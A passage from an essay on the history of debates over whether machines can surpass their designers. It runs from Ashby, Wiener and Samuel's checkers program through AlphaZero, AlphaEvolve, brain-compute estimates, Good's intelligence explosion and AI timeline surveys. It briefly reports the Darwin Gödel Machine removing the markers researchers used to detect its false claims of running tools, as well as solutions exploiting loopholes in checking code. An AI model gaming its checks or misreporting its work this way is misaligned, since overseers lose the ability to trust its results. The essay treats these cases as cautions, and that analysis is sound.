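He then answered the critic who says that a device can select only what its designer made it select. Medieval engineers, he suggested, must have thought that no machine could amplify a man's power, because no lever gives out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps a whole factory running, because he uses a little energy to release much more from the coal. Selection can likewise work in two stages. Suppose you know two plumbers. Choosing which one to ring takes one bit of information. Your secretary then finds his number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

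The plumber example also shows where the extra selection comes from. The secretary can find the number because somebody compiled the directory. A machine that selects better than its designer likewise needs a source of information other than the designer, just as the stoker needs coal. Ashby made this limit explicit in *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961). He held that we can make machines as intelligent as we please, but that neither they nor people can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. This largely concedes Bigelow and Wiesner's point without weakening the argument.

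Ashby had already built a device that did some selecting of this kind. The homeostat had four interconnected units, each with a needle that had to stay near the centre. Whenever the needles strayed too far, the machine switched to new internal settings taken from a table of random numbers, and it kept switching until the needles held steady. This was a very modest demonstration of intelligence, but the machine found settings that worked among about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby hadn't known in advance which ones would.

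### Wiener against Samuel

By the end of the 1950s, Samuel's checkers program had learned to beat him. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) used checkers programs to attack the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in. He argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. After 10 to 20 hours of play, he wrote, the learning programs could be markedly better at checkers than their programmers. People who had played against them also said that they showed originality.

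Samuel replied in *Science* that September that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, he wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except in an occasional malfunction. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of the passage, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the same sentence with the words "Wiener, to the contrary", which the other version omits. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

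This looks odd coming from Samuel, who a year earlier had written in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer can learn, in 8 or 10 hours, to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. What the program did helps explain how he could hold both views.

Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. The score was a weighted sum of features of the position, such as how freely each side could move. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve.

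The program learned by comparing its earlier scores with later ones. Suppose that mobility has a weight of 4 and control of the centre a weight of 2, and that the program is 2 points ahead on mobility and 1 behind in the centre. Its score is 4 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 6. After each side has moved, it looks ahead from the new position and gets 11. The later score takes in more of the game, so it is probably more reliable, which suggests that the earlier one was too low. The program should therefore give more weight to mobility, which raised the earlier score, and less to the centre, which lowered it. The program kept a running record of how closely each feature matched these corrections and used it to set the weights. When a feature ranked last too often, the program moved it to the back of the reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the front.

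Samuel also had the program play against itself, as two players he called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during play, while Beta's stayed fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a drastic change meant to get it out of a dead end. This method is close to Ashby's scheme of variation and selection by results, although most of the variation followed rules and wasn't random.

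In the first series of tests, which lasted 28 games, Alpha played extremely poorly for seven games and then improved. By the third set of seven, some fairly good amateurs found the program tricky but beatable, and by the end its play was described as "better-than-average", though it still hadn't learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. After Samuel made the learning more stable, Alpha played another 28 games, winning 18, losing 4 and drawing 6. A separate version, which learned by storing positions, saved about 53,000 of them and played very good openings, but its middle game hardly improved.

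Samuel fixed one part of the score, the rule that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent, and the program could not change it. If he had reversed the sign, the program would have become better and better at losing its pieces. He also needed the rule because a program that only compares its scores with its own later scores can make them agree perfectly by measuring something useless, such as the number of squares on the board, which is always the same.

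Samuel was right in one sense that nothing comes out of the machine which has not been put in, since the final weights result from the code and the games played. But in that sense every theorem is already in the axioms, and Samuel's own skill at checkers was already in his genes and the games he had played, so nothing follows about what a machine can achieve. If he meant that the programmer must have known beforehand whatever the machine comes to know, he was wrong. Wiener accepted in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964) that in one sense the designer builds in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but he added that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have had no difficulty in beating it.

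Samuel's program learned how to win at checkers, but Samuel unquestionably set winning as its goal. This is the sound part of his reply to Wiener, and it concerns the machine's will. Wiener's thesis was about the machine's performance, and the two men hardly disagreed about that.

They did differ over why the program beat Samuel. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), published in *Fortune*, reported that the program by then beat him consistently. Samuel put this down to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. If that were the whole explanation, this would be the kind of victory Ashby had set aside. But it can't be quite the whole explanation, because the same computer, running just as fast, had played extremely badly before it learned its weights. Still, the program looked up to 20 moves deep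 in some lines, so its wins don't show that it had better judgement than Samuel. They also don't show that it was very good, since Wiener noted that Samuel was no checkers expert and could beat the program again with a little more instruction and practice. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported much stronger play but conceded that the program still couldn't outplay masters.

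Samuel also told Burck that instructing a machine to be intelligent seems to take a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding, than duplicating the intelligence it simulates. People would therefore have to understand more and more to build better machines, and would stay ahead of them. This prediction has held up poorly, because engineers now routinely train neural networks to do things that nobody can explain how to do.

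### Two changes of mind

Wiener's confidence had limits. He described game-playing as having levels. At the lowest, a machine picks moves by a fixed policy. At the next, it improves the policy by studying past games. Above that, it has to judge how much of the past is still relevant, and so on. He saw no level at which machines would have to stop, but he expected that for a long time "there will always be some level at which the brain is better", even if that level kept moving up. This resembles Bishop's humanity gap, except that Wiener's gap moves and he didn't claim it would last forever.

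Wiener's friends expected master-level chess programs within 10 to 25 years. Wiener wouldn't commit himself, but his friends were right. The program Belle earned the rank of master in the United States in 1983. They also thought that people would then lose interest in chess, which hasn't happened.

In the early 1950s Wiener had been much more doubtful about what computers could do. *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), a set of draft comments on Wiener's paper of the same title, quotes him as denying that machines would soon turn speech into writing, translate between languages and do the work of file clerks and librarians without human help. Wiener did expect automatic factories, but he thought that the computer suffered from a "spatial inferiority" to the brain and was at a much lower level of organisation.

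Samuel observed that computers had done far better with information than Wiener expected, while the automatic factory was late because hardly anyone in the early 1950s had appreciated how much even menial factory work depends on vision. By 1981 Samuel expected computers to take over many of the tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. He said this would need smaller and faster devices, a better understanding of the tasks, new programs, and vast stores of machine-readable data to capture what Wiener had called "the whole experience of a lifetime". His point about data looks especially good in hindsight, given how language models learn.

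Within a decade, Wiener went from doubting the machines to warning about them. Samuel, remembered for his 1960 reply, came to expect more from computers than Wiener had at first, but he did not change his position on whether machines have a will. He still agreed with Wiener's earlier remark that the dangers of machines are those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and he called Wiener's later worries almost paranoid.

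### From AlphaZero to AlphaEvolve

Chess eventually provided a much cleaner test of Ashby's argument than checkers had. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver and colleagues, 2018) described AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind. Its designers gave it the rules and the result of each finished game, but no human games and no piece values. For each position, a neural network estimated who would win and which moves were worth examining, and a search used these estimates to choose a move. Training adjusted the network so that its estimates better matched the search's choices and the final results. The designers also added random noise to the move estimates at the start of each search so that the program would sometimes try moves it had rated poorly, which was also the purpose of Ashby's random source.

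AlphaZero began with random play. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the day, and in a later match of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost 6. It won while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, which is a stricter condition than Ashby's. Stockfish then judged positions by features people had written, much as Samuel's program did, so the match also supports Ashby's suspicion that human rules leave out some of the best play.

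It is harder to say that AlphaZero's designers put its skill at chess into it. They supplied the network's structure, the search method and the aim. AlphaZero learned which moves are good from about 44 million games, whose results depended on the rules of chess and not on the designers' beliefs about the game.

Unlike most work, however, a board game has its own test of success. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener said that a machine can learn to do anything like a game as long as there is an objective criterion of merit. Otherwise the task is like the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and nobody can learn to win. A wrong criterion could be worse than none. In the *Science* article, Wiener imagined a learning machine trained for nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points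 in a way that destroyed the country.

*AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system of the same name that extends the method to tasks for which people can write such a criterion as a computer program. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores it. Language models provide the variation by proposing changes to the program, and the evaluator's scores provide the selection. The system keeps a varied collection of good candidates to build on. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. It also sped up a calculation used to train Google's own language models and improved some known results in mathematics.

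The engineers who had worked on those data centres for years didn't have the better rule, so AlphaEvolve surpassed its designers at that task. But they did supply the evaluator, so Lovelace's objection still holds in a weaker form, that people have to know how to recognise success but not how to achieve it. This requires much less of people, as Ashby's mediocre player shows, but it still matters because a search will exploit any difference between what the evaluator rewards and what people want. When Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), they had to guard against solutions that scored well only because of loopholes in the checking code.

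The *Darwin Gödel Machine* of Zhang and colleagues (2025) is a coding system that rewrites its own code and keeps versions that do well on tests. It raised its score on a set of real programming tasks from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop it from falsely claiming to have run tools, and one version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the false claims. Samuel had seen why this can happen when he worried about a program that counts squares. He could prevent it by fixing one term in a sum, but prevention is much harder when the machine can edit the code that people use to check it.

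Nobody can write an evaluator for a good history book or a sensible pension policy. Companies that train language models get round this partly by asking people, or other models, to rate answers. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced, so a model trained this way can surpass its raters. But it can only do so reliably where the raters can tell good answers from answers that merely look good.

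### What the search costs

Even with a perfect evaluator, the search might take too long. Ashby devoted half of his 1956 paper to this problem, but his first calculation exaggerated it. He imagined ten white and ten black chessmen with six moves each, and asked how many possibilities a machine must search to find the best next two moves. He multiplied the options of all ten men together at every turn, and found that a machine testing a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years. But a chess player moves only one man at a time, so each turn has 60 options. Two turns for each side give 60⁴, or about 13 million possibilities, which the machine could test in 13 seconds. Ashby's general point still holds, because ten turns for each side would take the same machine about 10²² years.

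Ashby argued that such figures are upper limits, which apply only if the problem has no structure. Suppose an answer has a thousand parts, each with a hundred possible values. Testing every combination would take 100¹⁰⁰⁰ tests, which no computer could finish. If you can test each part separately, you need only 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one a second. Real problems usually lie between these extremes. Ashby also pointed to continuity. A small change to an aircraft's wing usually makes a small change to how it flies, so a designer can improve the wing step by step. Training a neural network depends on the same property. Finally, few problems are wholly new, and past experience rules out large parts of the search. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) gives a recent example. It describes a system similar to AlphaEvolve that beat the best known packing of 26 circles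 into a square after testing only 150 programs. This was possible because the language models that proposed the programs had already learned a great deal about programming.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) revived the objection in a much more precise form. They set out to prove that nobody can produce human-like intelligence by learning from data in any practical amount of time. They dispute the claim that today's methods will produce such intelligence, but they don't deny that human thinking might be a kind of computation or that a machine could think in principle.

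In this thought experiment, an engineer works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. She must find a program, within a fixed length limit, whose behaviour is human-like more often than chance by a non-negligible margin. The time she needs to find it must not grow explosively as the situations get more complex.

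The proof shows that such an engineer could solve another problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable. In that problem, you are given examples and must decide whether some short program reproduces them perfectly or no short program does better than chance, with a guarantee that one of the two is true. You could run the engineer's method on the examples and test the program it produces on fresh ones. If that program beats chance, a perfect one exists. But Hirahara had proved in 2022 that this problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling, routing and packing problems. A fast method for the engineer would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, but nearly all specialists believe that it is.

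The mathematics in van Rooij and colleagues' proof may be correct without supporting their conclusion that achieving human-like AI through machine learning is intractable. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the problem. The proof needs a learning method that succeeds on any examples it receives, including examples constructed to encode a very hard puzzle. An engineer who wants human-like behaviour needs a method that works on examples of human behaviour, and van Rooij and colleagues give no reason to think that these are among the hard cases. Similarly, nobody knows a fast way to factorise every large number, but anyone can see that a number ending in 0 is divisible by ten.

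Guerzhoy saw two obstacles to repairing the proof. You would need an exact definition of "human-like", so that you could prove something about human behaviour in particular. You would also have to account for the fact that every learning method is biased towards some patterns over others, and that a method with the right biases may quickly learn what a neutral one would never find. Children presumably have such biases, since they learn human behaviour from far less data than the theorem's engineer could have. This is close to Ashby's reply of 1956, that you can infer little about problems with structure from a bound for problems without it.

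Language models are also some direct evidence against reading the theorem as a limit on real systems. To succeed in the theorem's terms, the engineer only has to do noticeably better than chance, which is a very low standard. Language models predict what people will write next far better than chance, and they learned to do it from examples, so human writing, at least, must have some structure that existing methods can find. Neither the theorem nor Guerzhoy's reply shows how much more of it they can find, or how much data and computing power that would take.

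## The argument from growing computing power, and the forecasts

Warwick thought that machines would sooner or later have enough computing power for intelligence, however much it turned out to need, because computers keep growing and brains don't. His books, articles and interviews put the case in different ways, but the argument runs roughly like this:

- A creature's intelligence depends on the size, speed and organisation of its brain.
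- Machine brains are quickly getting bigger and faster, while human brains grow slowly if at all.
- Machines have further advantages over brains in calculation, memory, senses and communication.
- Therefore machines will match people in intelligence and then pass them.

Size is the easiest part of the first premise to measure, but it is a poor guide to intelligence. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. But nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, and the elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours. Brain size also tells us little about differences in intelligence between people. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*,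 found a correlation of 0.24, which means that brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in test scores. The premise therefore depends mostly on organisation, and nobody could chart its growth in 1997.

Warwick's idea of intelligence is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion. In *Cyborgs and I*, he takes intelligence to be something like the mental processes that a particular creature needs. A sea slug with a few brain cells is intelligent in its own way, and so are today's machines. But if intelligence is relative to the creature, there is no single scale on which a machine could overtake a person. His book *QI* partly addresses this problem. According to the Times Higher Education review *Slaves of the machines* (2000), he treated intelligence as having many dimensions and let people adapt his "hypersphere" test to their own specifications. A machine that is better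 than a person at algebra but worse at calming a frightened child could then count as more or less intelligent, depending on who chooses the dimensions. Only a machine that is better on every dimension would be more intelligent by everyone's measure.

Warwick's warnings require less than that. In an interview, Christopher's *Kevin Warwick*, he argued that people dominate the Earth because they combine intelligence with the power to act on it. By that argument, a machine would only have to outperform people in the abilities that bring control, such as planning, persuasion and the design of weapons.

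### The advantages of machines

Salon's 1999 profile *Professor cyborg* lists the advantages Warwick saw in computers. They calculate faster, remember more and make fewer mistakes in logic, and they can have sensors for ultrasound, infrared, X-rays and gamma rays. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Cybernetics*, Warwick adds that people can picture only three dimensions while computers handle hundreds. He considers communication perhaps the most important difference, because people have to turn their thoughts into speech, which is slow and error-prone.

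Machines can communicate far faster than people. Coupé and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* and found that speech conveys about 39 bits a second on average. A single network link in a modern data centre carries hundreds of billions. Processors also operate faster than neurons. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor's clock ticks billions of times. This doesn't mean a processor thinks faster than a brain, since billions of neurons work at once.

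Warwick's robots at Reading demonstrated the point about communication on a small scale. His group built small wheeled robots with ultrasonic sensors, called the Seven Dwarfs. Salon reports that one of them learned to move around a pen and then, over the internet, trained a robot in Buffalo, New York, to do the same. Warwick called this a fairly simple demonstration that robots learn and adapt. In Abram's *Professor Kevin Warwick* (2019), Warwick compared a learning robot to a small child, whose parents can't foresee what it will conclude, but said that the robot's senses make its experience even less like ours.

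The skill was trivial, but a person who has learned to ride a bicycle cannot send that ability to somebody in Buffalo. A quarter of a century later, a similar thought helped to change the mind of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Fortune (2023) reported that he had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI and had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He told the BBC that many copies of the same network can learn from different data and instantly share what they learn, as if 10,000 people knew whatever any one of them had just found out.

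These advantages don't prove that machines will reach human intelligence. Computers already beat people at arithmetic in the 1940s and could store more facts than anyone by the 1990s, yet they still couldn't follow a children's story. But the advantages do explain why defenders of strong AI say machines will be "at least" as intelligent as people. A machine that matched us in everything we do best would still have its speed, its memory and its ability to copy skills, so it would already be ahead overall. Warwick made this point to the British Association in 1995, as Connor (1995) reported in *Machines 'could take over planet'*. In BBVA OpenMind's *In the future we will link our brains with artificial intelligence systems*, he added that human intelligence will improve only slowly while AI will "shoot ahead". Chess supports his view, since programs passed master level, one beat the world champion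 in 1997, and they kept improving until no human player could compete with them.

### Warwick's dates

Warwick's dates varied a good deal. According to Connor, he predicted in 1995 that a computer would match *some* human thinking within 50 years, and that machines could begin to take over by the end of the twenty-first century. Tech Monitor, citing a newspaper's account of a British Association talk, reported him as saying that robots could be as intelligent as humans within 15 years. The blurb of his *March of the Machines* says that robots could match people "in 10 years". In 1999 he told Salon that computer brains would have roughly the power of human ones in 20 to 30 years. In 2013 he thought that a robot with a brain the size of a human one might be 10 to 15 years off. When BBVA OpenMind asked him about this six years later, he said that nobody had built one yet.

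Even the growth of computing power doesn't support the ten-year date. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, Bishop connects the runaway part of Warwick's forecast with Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every two years. A honeybee, a relative of the wasp, has about a million neurons, and a person has 86 billion. If computing power has to grow by the same factor, it must double more than 16 times, which takes about 33 years. A machine with a wasp's computing power in 1997 would have had only 32 times as much by 2007, and would have reached a person's around 2030.

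Other AI researchers found such forecasts embarrassing. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) and the committee of Britain's biggest AI society complained that Warwick distorted the field's image. They grouped him with Penrose, who denied that computers would ever be intelligent, and compared both men to astrologers, who draw on astronomy to tell the future. The comparison is a fair criticism of the forecast dates, but it is less fair to the argument from computing power, which includes a claim about hardware that people can check.

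### Comparing brains with chips

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1997) estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the brain. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do part of its job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Moravec estimated that a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which makes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach this level in the 2020s.

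His answer depends heavily on the choice of scale. The retina has around 100 million neurons, and the brain has fewer than 1,000 times as many, so scaling by neurons instead of volume gives about 10¹². The calculation also assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, and that the programs of the 1990s did everything the retina does.

Joseph Carlsmith (2020) compared several methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, one of which counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to imitate the effect of one signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not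 enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ are needed.

Nvidia's B200, a chip for AI that went on sale in 2024, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in neural networks. On Carlsmith's figure, then, one chip roughly equals one brain. The largest working AI data centre in September 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026) in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, was xAI's Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts. If each chip and its share of the cooling use about two kilowatts, that is enough for some 470,000 chips and about 10²¹ operations a second, the computing power of around a million brains. (A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the same electricity would supply 47 million of them.)

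Moravec's forecast about hardware was good, and Warwick's 1999 forecast looks good too if he meant only raw power. But the computing power of a B200 does not by itself give a machine human intelligence.

A brain needs time to learn, so the fair comparison may be with a whole upbringing. Thirty years last about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some twenty times as many, to train GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Yet when METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-4 on mostly software tasks, it had an even chance of success only on those that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Either Carlsmith's figure is too low or GPT-4 used its computing power poorly.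 The second explanation has some independent support, because software has kept improving. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

This helps Warwick's argument, because it means the organisation of machine brains has been improving as well as their size. It also means a chart of chip speeds could never have given him a date, since he would have needed to know how good the software would become and how good it has to be.

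The growth of hardware could stop, too. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose robots Warwick admired, gave the example of Apple's music player, the iPod, in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). The memory of a 400-dollar iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. If it had kept doubling every year, the iPod of 2017 would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but it didn't, because people had no use for so much music in their pockets. AI companies do have a use for more computing power. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, measured growth far faster than Moore's law, but much of it came from buying more chips, and companies can't multiply their spending forever.

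### Ladders and trees

Warwick's sequence of insect, cat and human assumes that each machine is a step towards the next. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, doubted that early successes were steps of this kind. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the best-known early critic of AI, took up this objection under the name of the first-step fallacy. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he recalled his brother Stuart's comparison with claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey closer to the moon, and a taller tree would bring it closer still, but no tree is tall enough, so getting there requires a different method.

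In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), Bar-Hillel imagined a text in which a child looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." Readers understand that "pen" means a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A machine couldn't work this out from a dictionary and a grammar. It would also need information about the sizes of things, and eventually something like a universal encyclopaedia. Bar-Hillel thought that giving a machine such an encyclopaedia was a fantasy, and concluded that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible.

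He was right about the translation programs of his day, which their builders could keep improving rule by rule without ever producing high-quality translations. Researchers eventually abandoned that approach for statistical methods and then for neural networks. But he was wrong that a machine could never have the necessary knowledge. Language models translate the sentence about the pen correctly because they learned the sizes of toys and pens, along with much else, from their training text.

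Machines also gained abilities in a different order from the one on the ladder. By 2026, they could write essays and prove new theorems, but nobody had built a robot that could hunt and climb like a cat. This counts against Warwick's reasoning but helps his conclusion, since builders may be able to match human intelligence without matching a cat's first.

Language models provide better evidence of continuous progress than Warwick had. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its builders use more computing power, a trend that held across many orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by about 11 per cent on their measure. But this trend in text prediction doesn't show how small the error must be before a model can do a lawyer's job, or whether reducing the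 error could ever be enough.

Brooks raised a different problem in the same 2017 essay. When a person does something well, we rightly assume that they can do a range of related things, and we then assume the same of machines. His example was a program that labels a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park. A person who could do this could also tell you what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, and whether you can eat it. The labelling program of 2017 could do none of this, so its performance on the one task was no evidence of the general competence we would expect in a person.

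Language models, many of which accept pictures, can now answer all of Brooks's questions about the frisbee. His advice about what to infer from a machine's performance still holds, because it didn't depend on how much machines could do. Finding out whether a machine has wide competence requires testing it on a wide range of tasks. One spectacular result in mathematics is little evidence of how well it would run a shop.

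### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes and belonged to the Ratio Club, thought machines wouldn't need people to keep improving them. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

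That date was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The argument also doesn't show that people will build the first machine, because Good assumes they will. A sceptic who thinks that machines will never match people can still accept the rest of the argument. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, Bishop agrees that a runaway would eventually happen if a program could reproduce all of human mentality, but he denies that a program could do so.

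The premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity is true but incomplete, because designers also need laboratories, factories and time. Even a brilliant chip design takes months to manufacture, and nobody knows whether a new way of training a network works until someone has used the computing power to test it. An ultraintelligent machine could waste fewer experiments than we do, but it would still have to run some.

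Good assumed a machine that surpasses people in all intellectual activities, but his argument doesn't need one. A machine that did AI research better than the researchers would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, even if it were bad at poetry.

The word "unquestionably" is the weak point. A machine that can design a better machine might produce only a slightly better one, and the next improvement might be harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the AI systems improve faster than the research gets harder. Suppose a team takes 12 months to double the ability of its AI systems, and that after each doubling the systems do all the research twice as fast as before. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second will take nine months, the third less than seven, and so on. In theory, any number of doublings would fit into four years,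 though physical limits would stop the process long before that. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second will take 18 months and the third 27, so the machines will keep improving, but more and more slowly.

Sceptics can point out that research gets harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. This does not rule out Good's intelligence explosion, because chips went through about 20 doublings in that time, and each needed only about 15 per cent more work than the one before. If every doubling had also made the researchers twice as productive, the explosion would have been well under way. Productivity didn't rise that fast because the researchers were people, and faster chips helped them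 with only parts of their work. The question is what happens when AI systems do more of that work.

### AI systems doing AI research

Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its language model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

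Both figures come from Anthropic, which notes that it used its own models to make the ratings behind the second. The first is easy to misread, because a machine could write all of a company's code without starting an intelligence explosion. If programming takes up 40 per cent of researchers' time and a machine makes it instant, they still have to do the other 60 per cent, so they work at most about 1.7 times as fast.

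OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI's target for a fully automated researcher is March 2028.

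An outside test found a gap of the kind Brooks described. Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents running on one of Anthropic's models the questions behind two research papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the agents' results and rejected both. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that the agents were better at carrying out research than at deciding what would make a convincing result.

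Something similar happens in ordinary software. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent. The number of finished releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match. Some step between writing code and producing something people want had become the bottleneck.

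All this is evidence that Good's process has begun in a weak form, in which machines help people improve machines faster. The explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, and none of this is yet evidence of that.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

For more than fifty years, people who build AI have been asked to predict when machines will match human intelligence. Donald Michie, another of Turing's wartime colleagues and the founder of AI research at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when a computer would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. He reported their answers in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Very few expected this within ten years, and the middle answer was about 50 years, or the early 2020s.

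The research group AI Impacts has repeated a more precise question several times. It asks researchers who publish at the main AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a later one. The date by which respondents as a group gave machines a 50 per cent chance of reaching this level hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

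The same surveys give a reason to be cautious about such dates. Some of the researchers were asked instead when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two answers should be close, but in the 2023 survey they were 69 years apart, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The researchers evidently did not have a settled view before they were asked.

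In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a demanding kind of AGI, defined as a system better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of prediction. Someone who held both expert medians would give only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

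In July 2026, forecasters on the public site Metaculus predicted that the first "general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. To qualify, a system must pass a long conversational test against expert judges, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming.

| Forecast | Who answered | What has to happen | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
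| Michie, early 1970s | 67 computer scientists | Adult human intelligence | about 2022 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | Better than 90 per cent of professionals in all desk work | 2050, if before 2100 |
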